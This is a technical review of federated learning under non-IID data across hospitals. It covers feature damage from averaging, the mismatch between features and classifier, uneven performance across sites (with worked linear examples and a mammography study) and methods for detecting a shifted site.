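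A separate comparison by Zhu and colleagues supports the finding about depth. They measured how far the averaged model's weights and features were from the local model's at each layer. The distance between weights shrank with depth, except at the classifier, while the distance between features grew. For the ResNets, they used four distance measures, including mean squared difference and cosine similarity.

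They suggest that drift in the weights may not be the root cause of the drop in accuracy. The multiplication example supports a weaker conclusion, that drift is necessary but a modest amount is enough because later layers compound it. In that chain, each averaged weight is 0.75 away from site A's weight, whatever the depth, but the averaged output is off by $0.56x$ after one pair of layers, $1.44x$ after two and $2.81x$ after three. Without drift, there would be no error.

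### What makes the damage larger or smaller

Averaging did more damage when the local models trained for longer between averages. Zhu and colleagues kept the total number of epochs fixed, at 100 in one group of experiments and 500 in another, and varied how often the server averaged the models. Longer local training compressed each class's features more tightly, but averaging then caused a larger relative change. For hospitals, averaging less often reduces communication but gives the local models more time to diverge.

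Residual connections reduced the damage from averaging. They add the input of a block of layers to its output, so later layers receive earlier features both directly and through the block. When the researchers removed these connections from ResNet18 and ResNet34, averaging changed the features more, particularly early in training. They suggest that the connections pass less damaged early features to deeper layers. The connections may also do harm when sites use different scanners, because the longer skip connections of a U-Net carried scanner differences to late layers.

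Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also reduced the loss of accuracy and the changes in the features. With random starting weights, the deeper layers began to settle only after the early layers had. Pretrained early layers already produce useful features, so they need to change less and disrupt the deeper layers less. All of these federations had one domain per site, so the comparisons don't separate the damage caused by differences in visual style from the damage that would occur even between similar sites.

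Results from a pretrained language model also suggest that averaging does more harm in the deeper layers. *FedTreeLoRA* (2026) fine-tunes the 24-layer RoBERTa-Large on four language-understanding datasets, with label skew between sites, and compares averaging layers 1 to 12 with averaging layers 13 to 24. Averaging the shallow half was more stable, while averaging the deep half often gave lower accuracy than each site training alone. The comparison doesn't involve feature shift, and in a pretrained model the shallow layers probably have less to learn.

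Zhu and colleagues also tried personalisation, in which each site keeps its own version of some layers instead of averaging them. They kept the classifier local in one run and the batch normalisation layers in another. In further runs they kept progressively more of the feature extractor local, starting with the first convolutional layer and then adding a block at a time. After 30 rounds, keeping more of the feature extractor local generally gave more compact features within each class and smaller changes at averaging. The smaller changes partly follow from the setup, because a model that shares no layers can't change at averaging. But the result fits the explanation that damage accumulates across layers, since a site that keeps its own early layers passes undamaged features to the shared ones.

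Refitting the classifier was the simplest repair. The researchers froze the averaged feature extractor and trained only the classifier on each site's own data for ten epochs. On DomainNet, this improved both alignment and test accuracy at every stage of training they examined.

### Averaged features transfer better

Averaging improved the features by one measure. After the last round, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on features from each layer of the averaged model and of each local model, using images from several DomainNet sites. The averaged model's features worked well across domains, while each local model's features worked well for its own domain and worse for the others. They conclude that averaging combines knowledge from several sites, even though it loses some of what each local model had learned about its own site's data.

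The scatter is harder to interpret partly because a local model has just spent ten epochs on 500 images, so compact features for those images could partly reflect memorisation. High within-class variance also doesn't prove that information is missing. For example, one feature might be $-1$ for every cat and $1$ for every dog, while a second is $5$ or $-5$ equally often in both classes. The normalised within-class variance is then 0.96, close to its maximum, but a classifier that uses only the first feature makes no mistakes.

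Accuracy may drop because averaging destroys information in the features, or because it leaves the information intact but in a form that no longer suits the classifier. A linear probe helps distinguish these explanations because it replaces the classifier without changing the features.

### How much of the loss is a mismatch

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Feature-Classifier Mismatch in Federated Learning via Prompt-Driven Feature Transformation*, argue that the main problem is the mismatch between the features and the classifier. They took a model trained with FedAvg, inserted one linear layer between the feature extractor and the classifier, and trained only that layer on each site's data. Under feature shift, with one domain and 1,000 training images per site, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.5% on PACS and from 63.5% to 67.2% on DomainNet. Under label skew on CIFAR-10, it rose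 from 60.1% to 70.7%.

They interpret these gains as evidence that FedAvg already learns a strong feature extractor and a strong classifier, but that the two don't fit together at each site. The experiment supports the claim about the extractor better than the claim about the classifier. If the inserted layer multiplies the features by a matrix $M$ and the classifier multiplies the result by $W$, their combined effect is the single matrix $WM$. As long as $W$'s rows are linearly independent, a suitable $M$ can make that product equal to any new classifier. The inserted layer can therefore override the old classifier completely, so the gain would be possible even if that classifier were poor. In the CIFAR-10 test, replacing the classifier outright gave 71.4%, nearly the same as inserting the layer.

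Part of the CIFAR-10 gain probably comes from fitting each site's mix of classes, because each site's test images had the same mix as its training images. That advantage should matter less on PACS and DomainNet, where the sites differ mainly in style.

Wu and colleagues also found that the angle between features and classifier weights wasn't strongly related to accuracy. They point out that the size of the features and the classifier's offsets affect the result too. Their measure differs from the one Zhu and colleagues used, but their finding is a reason to rely more on the accuracy gained by refitting than on alignment scores.

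A mismatch can also harm the features later in training. At the start of a round, each site adapts its feature extractor to a classifier that doesn't suit it, and the sites adapt in different directions. Wu and colleagues found that the sites' gradients differed more when the mismatch persisted. *Why Go Full?*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, reports that gradient size jumps after each averaging step and interprets this as a mismatch between layers.

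Wu and colleagues designed FedPFT to remove the mismatch during training. In each round, a site first adjusts a few parameters of its own and a shared transformation layer for four epochs, so that its features suit the frozen global classifier. It then trains the rest of the model for one epoch. FedPFT reached 77.7% on PACS and 70.4% on DomainNet. Inserting a linear layer after FedAvg training gave only part of that improvement, which suggests that the FedAvg feature extractor was itself worse.

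The most detailed evidence that useful features survive averaging comes from *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), which researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences presented at an ICML workshop in 2026. "Non-IID" means that the sites' data follow different distributions, which here differ only by label skew. Ten sites trained on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds of five epochs each. The main experiments used networks in which local training removed 99.9% of the weights, because small networks are easier to analyze.

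With the most severe skew on CIFAR-10, the averaged model's accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 68.3% when every site had the same mix of classes. A linear probe on the frozen features reached 64.7%. Refitting the existing classifier for five epochs on only 200 class-balanced images raised accuracy to 53.3%.

The researchers also fed the skewed model's features into the classifier from the evenly trained model. Accuracy was 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it rose to 66.3% after a linear transformation that matched the two models' features. So the skewed model's features still contained most of the class information, but in a different arrangement.

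Their other main argument is weaker. For each class, they searched the averaged network for a small set of channels sufficient to recognise it. They found sets that scored 100% even for cats and deer, which the full model never classified correctly. But they scored each set only on images of its own class, so channels that produced the answer "cat" for every image would also score 100% on cats.

The researchers repeated the tests with unpruned networks. The mismatch remained, but the features had lost more than those of the pruned networks. A linear probe reached 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for a model trained on evenly mixed data. Training a new linear classifier therefore still left a gap of 8.4 points, compared with 3.6 points for the pruned networks.

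| Data | Difference between sites | Averaged model | New linear layer on frozen features | Better model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 71.5% | 75.5% | 77.7% (FedPFT) |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 63.5% | 67.2% | 70.4% (FedPFT) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | Class mix | 49.9% | 65.8% | 74.2% (same class mix at every site) |
| CIFAR-10, pruned network | Class mix | 43.1% | 64.7% | 68.3% (same class mix at every site) |

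In every row, a new linear layer recovers at least half of the gap between the averaged model and the better one, but never all of it. The share is about 65% on PACS and 53% on DomainNet, compared with 65% and 86% on CIFAR-10. Much of the information survives averaging and needs a better-suited classifier, but the features are also worse than they could be, so neither explanation is enough alone.

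The figures for feature shift are less certain than those for label skew. FedPFT is a better method rather than an upper limit, and its extra layer makes the network larger. The CIFAR-10 probes were trained on images pooled from all sites, and hospitals couldn't pool theirs. But on PACS and DomainNet, each site trained the new layer on only its own labelled images, so a hospital with enough labels could make the same repair.

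## Why one shared model fits some sites better than others

A linear model lets us study unequal performance separately from damage to features. It has no hidden layers, and averaging the parameters of two linear models averages their outputs, so the layer-by-layer damage cannot occur. The shared model can still perform much worse at one hospital than at the other.

Suppose the two hospitals from the earlier example, where A's scanner reads $x=s$ and B's reads $x=2s+1$, both predict $s$ with $\hat y=wx+c$. Each hospital reaches zero error alone, A with $(w,c)=(1,0)$ and B with $(0.5,-0.5)$. A shared model has mean squared errors of

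$$E_A=(w-1)^2+c^2,\qquad E_B=(2w-1)^2+(w+c)^2$$

No choice of $w$ and $c$ makes both zero. A's own model has an error of 2 at hospital B, which is worse than the error of 1 that B would get by always predicting the average patient.

If the hospitals have equal numbers of images and each trains to convergence before the server averages their models, the averaged model is $(0.75,-0.25)$. Its error is 0.125 at A and 0.5 at B. The single model with the lowest average error across the two hospitals is $(6/11,-3/11)$, with errors of 0.281 at A and 0.083 at B. Pooled training would find this model.

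The hospitals and their data are the same in both cases, but A does better when the two trained models are averaged, and B does better with pooled training. B's readings are larger and more spread out, so the same small error in $w$ adds five times as much prediction error at B as at A. Pooled training accounts for this difference, unlike averaging, so it gives a $w$ close to the value that fits B best.

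The numbers of images matter too:

| Images at A and B | Pooled training: error at A, B | Train to convergence, then average: error at A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.281, 0.083 | 0.125, 0.500 |
| Nine times as many at A | 0.050, 0.847 | 0.005, 1.620 |
| Nine times as many at B | 0.452, 0.003 | 0.405, 0.020 |

### Three causes of an uneven result

The first cause is that the sites need different models, and no single model of the chosen kind can fit them all. Pooled training doesn't remove this cause, and in the example it still leaves both hospitals with errors they wouldn't have if each trained its own model.

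The second cause is drift during long local training. *FedAvg* can converge to a model that is not the best shared one. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) shows this with two clients that hold one data point each. As the number of local steps grows, the final model moves towards the average of the clients' own best models. Smaller steps move it back towards the best shared model. In the hospital example, with equal numbers of images, ten local steps per round with $\eta=0.05$ lead to about $(0.68,-0.25)$. The errors are 0.16 at A and 0.33 at B, so ten steps are enough to change which hospital has the larger error.

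Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out how far the stopping point can move when every site's loss is quadratic, as it is here. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest curvature of any site's loss, and let $\zeta$ be the root-mean-square size of the sites' gradients at the best shared model. $\zeta$ measures how strongly the sites still pull in different directions there. Local training helps a federation converge in fewer rounds by evening out progress between steep and shallow directions. Let $\chi$ be the largest allowed ratio between the fastest and slowest progress, where 1 is perfectly even. For a broad class of local update rules, the smallest worst-case distance from the best model is then

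$$\zeta\,\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}}$$

Full local training corresponds to $\chi=1$. If the loss is half the squared error, the two-hospital example has $\mu=0.76$, $L=5.24$ and $\zeta=0.53$, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.30 on the distance, which is actually 0.21. One step per round corresponds to $\chi=L/\mu$, which makes the distance zero but loses the faster convergence.

The distance is also zero if $\zeta=0$, which means that one model is best at every site. *FedSplit* (2020) identifies the same exception. So with quadratic losses, drift does lasting harm only when no single model is best at every site. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because averaging can also damage their features.

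Chen, Huang and Ye (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity*, observed a similar persistent disagreement in a real network. They trained a ResNet-10 across four sites, each with images from a different domain, and tracked whether local training raised or lowered each parameter. In one randomly chosen layer, almost half the parameters moved the same way in more than 90 of 100 rounds. Likewise, in the linear example after convergence, A raises $w$ and B lowers it each round, and the average cancels the two changes.

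The third cause is weighting by sample count, which both *FedAvg* and pooled training do. When A has nine times as many images as B, even the pooled model does little better at B than predicting the average patient. Equal weights aren't necessarily fairer. Chen and colleagues argue that sample-count weights neglect domains with few images, while equal weights overemphasize clients with few images.

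*FedAvg* also favours large sites in a way that pooled training doesn't. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proves that if sites have equal weights but take different numbers of local steps, *FedAvg* minimises an objective that weights each site by its number of steps. In ordinary *FedAvg*, a site with more images has a larger weight and also takes more steps, so the two effects multiply. The largest FedISIC centre has about 28 times the weight of the smallest and takes about 28 times as many steps, so with short steps its loss counts almost 800 times as much in the objective.

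Pooled training removes drift and the extra weight that sites gain from additional steps, but sites still need different models, and those with more images still carry more weight. Pooling also doesn't always help. *When More is Less* (2023) compared models trained on one hospital's data with models that also used data from a second hospital. Adding the second hospital's data often lowered accuracy on the worst-served group, even when the test data came from that second hospital. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations introduced by the extra data.

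### When a larger model can identify the scanner

The two hospitals need different linear models only because the input doesn't include which scanner produced the reading. If it also included a number $z$, equal to 0 at A and 1 at B, the single formula $\hat y=x-z(0.5x+0.5)$ would be exactly right at both. A larger network could learn such a rule without being given $z$, provided the scanner can be identified from the image.

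Brain scans usually carry information about the site they came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain MRI scans from six ABIDE I sites to $12\times12\times12$ voxels and trained a simple classifier to predict the site. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 for predicting the person's sex. Features from deep layers of trained networks scored about 0.9, as did features from untrained networks. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result. Site could also be predicted from brain connectivity, the kind of input used in the ABIDE I test bed, with a score of 0.81. Rahbar did little preprocessing, so the scans kept differences that a more thorough pipeline might have reduced.

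*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a similar result for images of blood cells. Using features from 11 networks, a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which of four scanners had produced an image, even among white blood cells of a single type. Yet diagnostic classifiers trained on one scanner's features did much worse on features from the other scanners. The features contained the scanner's identity, but a classifier trained on only one scanner had not learned to use it.

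A more flexible model would not remove all the error either, because in the two-hospital example the same reading can mean different things at A and B. If $s$ follows a normal distribution, the best straight line has an average error of about 0.18, and the best possible function of $x$ still has an average error of about 0.13. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about the scanner. A real scan has thousands of pixels, including background and noise, so it usually contains enough information to remove most of that uncertainty.

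Federated training also makes a scanner-dependent rule harder to learn. A pooled batch can contain images from both scanners, so the network gains by telling them apart. During local training, each hospital's copy trains on images from only one scanner and gains nothing from recognising it. This disadvantage disappears if each hospital takes a single full-data step per round, because that matches pooled training. The longer each hospital trains between averages, the more its copy can improve by learning a rule for its own scanner alone.

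Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, offer some evidence that larger networks reduce the harm from drift. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the distance between local and global models shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the network's width. In the limit of infinite width, and with small steps, *FedAvg* matches pooled training. They also trained convolutional networks of four widths on CIFAR-10, with ten sites and strong label skew. The skew lowered accuracy, relative to evenly mixed data, by 44.9 points in the narrowest network and by 2.4 points in one 32 times as wide. They didn't test feature shift, and a federated model that matched pooled training would still fit the sites as unevenly as a pooled model does.

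### Film and digital mammography

*Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* (Ali, Müller and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of these causes because it includes local-only, pooled and federated training. One simulated site had 2,864 training and validation images from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms. The other had 16,370 fully digital images from VinDr-Mammo. The task was to classify lesions as benign or malignant. Malignant cases made up 41% of the film images and 12% of the digital ones.

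The researchers trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin V2-T. Federated training ran for 100 rounds of three local epochs each, with each site's model weighted by its number of images. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

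| Training | Film, ResNet-50 | Digital, ResNet-50 | Film, Swin | Digital, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own images only | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The other site's images only | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| *FedAvg* | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| FedProx | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| FedBN | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

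With ResNet-50, the film site lost 0.11 by joining the federation. It also lost 0.03 of that under pooled training, which suggests that the sites need different models or that the digital site's greater weight hurt the film site. Federated training accounts for the other 0.08. With Swin, the film site lost 0.07 under pooled training and another 0.04 from federated training. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.01 to 0.03 for these film results, so the division is rough.

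The digital site's AUC understates its loss. Ali and colleagues also measured precision, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, with the threshold set to catch 90% of malignant lesions. With ResNet-50, precision on digital images was 0.83 for local-only training, 0.87 for pooled training and 0.49 for *FedAvg*. About half the lesions flagged by the federated model were benign, compared with about one in six for the site's own model.

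On film, the federated ResNet-50 flagged 86% of malignant lesions at the usual threshold of 0.5, but its precision was only 0.42, compared with 0.39 if it had flagged every lesion. Ali and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately at each site. This would correct excessive flagging, but it can't improve the AUC, because a threshold doesn't change how the model ranks the lesions.

#### The controls

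To check whether federated training itself caused the losses, Ali and colleagues split each collection evenly between two sites and trained ResNet-50 with *FedAvg*. The AUC was 0.75 on film and 0.97 on digital images, compared with 0.73 and 0.96 for central training on the same collections. Federated training therefore worked well when the sites had similar data.

When the digital training set was also reduced to 2,434 images, close to the film site's 2,301 in that experiment, the film AUC under *FedAvg* rose from 0.62 to 0.68, nearly matching the 0.70 from pooled training on the balanced data. But the digital AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Having fewer images doesn't explain this drop, since pooled training on the same reduced set still reached a digital AUC of 0.95.

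Ali and colleagues conclude that the difference between film and digital images matters more than the difference in dataset size. This understates the effect of size on the film site, where balancing the datasets closed most of the gap to pooled training. However, balancing moved the performance loss to the digital site, much as a different compromise did in the linear example. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of label skew, because balancing removed only benign digital images, which raised the malignant share at the digital site from 12% to 78%.

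#### The failed corrections

None of the three corrections closed the gap consistently. FedProx adds a penalty for moving away from the global model, SCAFFOLD adjusts each local step for the estimated difference between the site's gradient and the average one, and FedBN leaves each site its own batch normalisation layers. The only improvement on film was with FedProx and Swin, from 0.57 to 0.58, which is well within the variation between runs.

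These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they look. Ali and colleagues report only one penalty strength for FedProx. They ran SCAFFOLD without momentum but at the same learning rate as the other methods, which used momentum, so it may have learned more slowly. Swin V2 uses layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, so FedBN should behave like FedAvg on it. Yet FedBN's digital AUC with Swin was 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.91 for FedAvg, which suggests unstable runs or a fault in the implementation.

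The study has only two sites, and they differ in image type, size and label mix at the same time. Some concept shift is likely too, because the researchers converted radiologists' suspicion scores into benign or malignant labels for the digital images, whereas the film labels come from verified pathology. Film is now uncommon in rich countries' screening programmes. Ali and colleagues use the difference between film and digital images as a stand-in for differences between modern scanners, which are probably smaller.

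### Measuring unevenness

A model can score well overall and still perform poorly at one site. On the combined mammography test set, the federated ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.93, mainly because most of the images were digital. A model can also raise its combined AUC by recognising the site, because film lesions were more often malignant. Giving every film image a high score and every digital image a low one, regardless of the lesion, would produce an AUC of 0.63.

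Researchers usually measure unevenness in one of three ways. The first is the spread of performance across sites. If $P_k$ is the score at site $k$ and $\bar P$ is the average across $K$ sites, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(P_k-\bar P)^2$$

Many papers report the standard deviation instead, but it can be small because every site does badly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on PACS, MOON had a smaller standard deviation than FedAvg (9.6 points compared with 11.7) but was less accurate on all four visual domains.

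Another measure is the score at the worst site. In the same researchers' digit experiments, *FedAvg* averaged 81.2% across four domains but only 51.1% on computer-generated digits. But some sites have harder images, whatever the training method. On PACS, art paintings scored 52.5% and sketches 77.5%, although each supplied three of the ten sites. These results have no local-only baseline, so they can't show how much of that gap comes from sharing a model. In the mammography study, which has such a baseline, the gap between digital and film was 0.33 under *FedAvg* but already 0.23 when each site trained alone.

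The third measure is the number of sites that do worse with the shared model than they would alone. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, define the opposite quantity, the share of sites that the global model satisfies:

$$\text{appeal}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\{f_k(w)<\rho_k\}$$

Here $f_k(w)$ is the global model's loss at site $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the highest loss the site will accept, such as the loss of its own local model. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the linear example, the appeal is zero in every row of the table because both hospitals can reach zero error alone. *FedAvg* with ResNet-50 also lowered AUC at both mammography sites, though by only 0.01 at the digital site.

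This last measure matters most to a hospital deciding whether to join, because the hospital could train its own model instead. It needs to know whether joining would improve predictions for its own patients, however large or small the spread is. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, list computation, networking, compliance and infrastructure as costs of joining, and argue that one set of averaging weights often can't satisfy every site.

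If a site compares the new global model with its own latest local model in every round, the result can mislead because accuracy drops temporarily after averaging. It is fairer to compare the final models, with the local-only model trained as carefully as the federated one.

Elhussein and colleagues use a stricter test for methods that give each site its own version of the model. They count a site as a success only if its version beats both local-only training and *FedAvg*. On skin-lesion images from four hospitals, none of the ten methods they tested succeeded at any hospital. Local-only training had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53.1, compared with 43.3 for *FedAvg*.

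Training a shared model to satisfy as many sites as possible can disadvantage a hospital with unusual scanners. The method that Cho and colleagues propose gives almost no weight to sites that the model already satisfies or is far from satisfying, and concentrates on those near the threshold. This can raise the number of satisfied sites by neglecting the hardest site. The hospital can still compare the shared model with its own on patients that neither model has seen, and keep the better one. But with few labelled test cases, it may not be able to tell a gain of a few points from chance.

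## Detecting a shifted site without seeing its data

Test accuracy is a slow way to discover that one hospital's images differ from the others', because it needs enough labelled patients at every site. The server has no images to compare. In ordinary FedAvg it receives only the sites' parameters, though sites can also send small summaries of their data. The server has to use these to work out which site differs, by how much and at which layers. Knowing the type of difference also helps in choosing a remedy. *When to Adapt?* (Shiranthika and Saeedi, 2026) found that making images more alike suited differences in appearance, while personalised models suited differences in anatomy.

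### Distances between weights

The simplest signal of a shifted site is how far local training moves its weights from the global model. This distance also depends on how long the site trains, so the largest FedISIC centre could move much further than the smallest even if every centre used the same camera. Weights can move without changing what the network computes, for example if a unit's incoming weights and bias double and its outgoing weights halve. The server could compare the directions of the updates instead, but these differ too when sites have different mixes of diagnoses. Brännvall argues that weight distances, gradient directions and losses all become unreliable when sites have little data.

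### Comparing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store a running mean and variance for each feature. Unless the sites keep these layers to themselves, the server receives the statistics along with the weights. If the two hospitals in the earlier example normalise their scanner readings, A's layer stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and B's stores 1 and 4. For normal distributions, a standard measure of the gap is the 2-Wasserstein distance:

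$$W_2=\sqrt{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2}=\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$$

The server can compare the sites' statistics at every normalisation layer, which gives a rough picture of where the sites differ. However, the statistics depend on each site's weights as well as its data. Once site B's first layer has learned to correct for its scanner, the statistics after that layer match site A's. The comparison is cleaner if every site runs its images through the same global model before local training.

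Differences in patients also change the statistics. Suppose a feature averages 0 for benign lesions and 1 for malignant ones on any machine. At the two mammography sites, where 12% and 41% of lesions were malignant, it would average 0.12 and 0.41. The server would detect this difference even though the scanners didn't cause it.

### Distances between whole distributions

Two sites can have the same mean and variance but different distributions, for example if one site mixes scans from two machines. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice for single numbers is $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For sites with distributions $P$ and $Q$,

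$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x,x'$ are independent cases from $P$ and $y,y'$ are independent cases from $Q$. If the sites are alike, cases from different sites are as similar as cases from the same site, and the result is zero.

For example, two patients with $s=-1$ and $s=1$ would have readings of $-1$ and $1$ on hospital A's scanner, and $-1$ and $3$ on hospital B's. The average similarity, including each reading's similarity to itself, is 0.568 within A, 0.500 within B and 0.318 between them. The squared MMD is therefore $0.568+0.500-2\times0.318=0.43$. For the hospitals' full normal distributions, it is 0.16.

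*Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet, 2026) describes the same calculation as a distance between averages. A site's kernel mean embedding is the function $\mu(z)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$, the average similarity between the site's cases and any point $z$. MMD is the distance between two sites' embeddings. The expected squared error of an embedding estimated from $n$ cases is a constant divided by $n$, where the constant is about 0.42 for hospital A's readings. Two hospitals with identical scanners and two patients each would therefore have an average squared MMD of 0.42, almost the same as in the small example. With 100 patients each, chance would contribute only about 0.01, so the true difference of 0.16 would stand out.

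A site can't simply send its exact embedding, because writing it down requires every case. Fermanian and colleagues instead use random Fourier features. All sites share $D$ random weights $w_s$ and offsets $b_s$, and each site sends the averages of

$$\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_s x+b_s),\qquad s=1,\dots,D$$

over its own cases. The ordinary distance between two such lists approximates the MMD, and more accurately as $D$ grows. With $w=1$ and $b=0$, the cosine averages 0.61 at hospital A and 0.07 at hospital B. Real images need many more such numbers, and the site would normally apply the method to features from a shared network instead of to pixels.

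### Distribution profiles

Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, designed a system called Feroma in which each site sends a short profile of its data every round. A site builds the profile in four steps:

1. It runs its images through the shared model and sends the lowest and highest value of each feature in the last hidden layer. The server combines these into one range per feature.
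2. Every site uses the same random seed to generate 200 artificial points within those ranges, and fits a principal component analysis (PCA) to them. PCA finds the directions in which points vary most, and because the points are identical, every site gets the same reduction to ten numbers per image.
3. The site calculates the mean and variance of these ten numbers over all its images and for each class separately. To stop a site from having exactly the same profile every time, it averages the results from three random subsets, each containing about half the images.
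4. It adds random noise and sends the result.

With ten classes, the profile has 220 numbers, or about 0.35% of the size of the smallest model tested. The class statistics help separate scanner differences from differences in case mix, which the overall statistics can't do alone. However, PCA on artificial points mostly picks out features with a wide range, even if the sites differ in another feature.

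Li, Fenoglio and colleagues prove that the distance between noise-free profiles bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance from above and below, under assumptions that include normally distributed features. The bounds can be loose. For the two hospitals' readings, the means differ by 1 and the variances by 3, so the profile distance is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, while the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1.41.

Feroma uses the distances to decide which sites' models to combine, so its results measure the whole system, not how often it identifies a shifted site. Its accuracy on MNIST, averaged over several kinds and degrees of shift, was 90.7%, compared with 76.6% for the next best method. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from one hospital, it scored 72.4% and FedDrift scored 72.3%. The large gains came from shifts that the researchers created artificially.

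A site can also describe its data without sending anything to the server. In Brännvall's proposed method, each site joins its features and labels into one table, applies PCA, and keeps the 32 largest eigenvalues, which measure the data's spread along its main directions. The shared model takes these eigenvalues as an extra input, much like the variable $z$ that identified the scanner in the earlier linear example. The server never receives the eigenvalues, so it can't use them to find an unusual site.

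Some shifts also leave the eigenvalues unchanged, such as adding a constant offset or turning every image upside down, which only rearranges the pixels. On clothing images rotated by a different angle at each group of sites, the method still reached 89.5%, compared with 78.9% for FedAvg. But Brännvall trained the conditioned model on pooled data, which may explain much of that gain.

### Activation patterns on shared images

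*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) compares how local models respond to the same images. The server needs a fixed probe set of $m$ images, which it runs through the global model and each local model. The method is for networks whose units output $\max(0,z)$, so each unit is either on ($z>0$) or off for a given image.

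For each layer $l$ with $n_l$ units, the server calculates an affinity for every pair of probe images $i$ and $j$:

$$K_l(i,j)=1-\frac{\text{number of units that are on for one image and off for the other}}{n_l}$$

An affinity of 1 means that the two images switch on exactly the same units. Reordering the units has no effect, and neither does the harmless rescaling of weights described above. The distance between the global model and a local model at layer $l$ is

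$$d_l=\lVert K_l^{\text{global}}-K_l^{\text{local}}\rVert_F$$

Suppose a layer has four units and the probe set has two images. In the global model the images agree on three units, so their affinity is 0.75. After local training they agree on only one, so their affinity falls to 0.25. The affinity matrix contains this entry twice, so $d_l=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71$.

CKA, described earlier, could also compare the models on such a probe set. What Pérez-Corral and colleagues add is a way of combining the layers:

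$$D=d_1+\sum_{l=2}^{L}\Big(\prod_{r=1}^{l-1}e^{-\beta d_r}\Big)d_l$$

A large difference in an early layer reduces the weight of every later layer. The stated reason is that once two models divide up the images differently at the start, later differences add little information. $\beta$ is set to 1 throughout.

This weighting can give a lower $D$ to a site that differs more overall. If a site differs from the global model only in the second layer, by 5, then $D=5$. If it also differed by 1 in the first layer, $D$ would fall to $1+5e^{-1}=2.8$. $D$ also depends on the size of the probe set, because $d_l$ adds up changes over all pairs of images. With 128 images, a typical change of 0.05 in the affinities gives $d_1\approx6.4$, which multiplies the second layer's distance by about 0.002, so $D$ measures almost entirely the first layer. That may suit scanner differences, but the server should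 also look at each $d_l$ separately to find which layers have changed.

To find unusual sites, the server compares each site's divergence $D_c$ with the median across sites in that round:

$$z_c=\frac{D_c-\mathrm{median}(D)}{\mathrm{MAD}+\varepsilon}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sites' values from their median, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose ten sites have divergences of 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.0. The median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last site scores 20 and the one before it scores 2. With the mean and standard deviation, the last site would score only about 3, because its own value inflates both.

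#### What the tests covered

Pérez-Corral and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each site trained for one epoch per round, and the probe set was 128 images drawn evenly from the same dataset.

They first used unaltered clothing images at every site to see how the divergence responds to label skew. When the sites had similar class mixes, their divergences settled at similar values. With strong skew, the divergences were higher, and some sites stood out persistently.

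The detection test used ten sites with moderate label skew. One site was chosen at random, and its images were altered with changes such as noise, rotation or blurring. On both datasets, the altered site had a much higher score than the others across rounds, and its divergence didn't settle at the same level as theirs.

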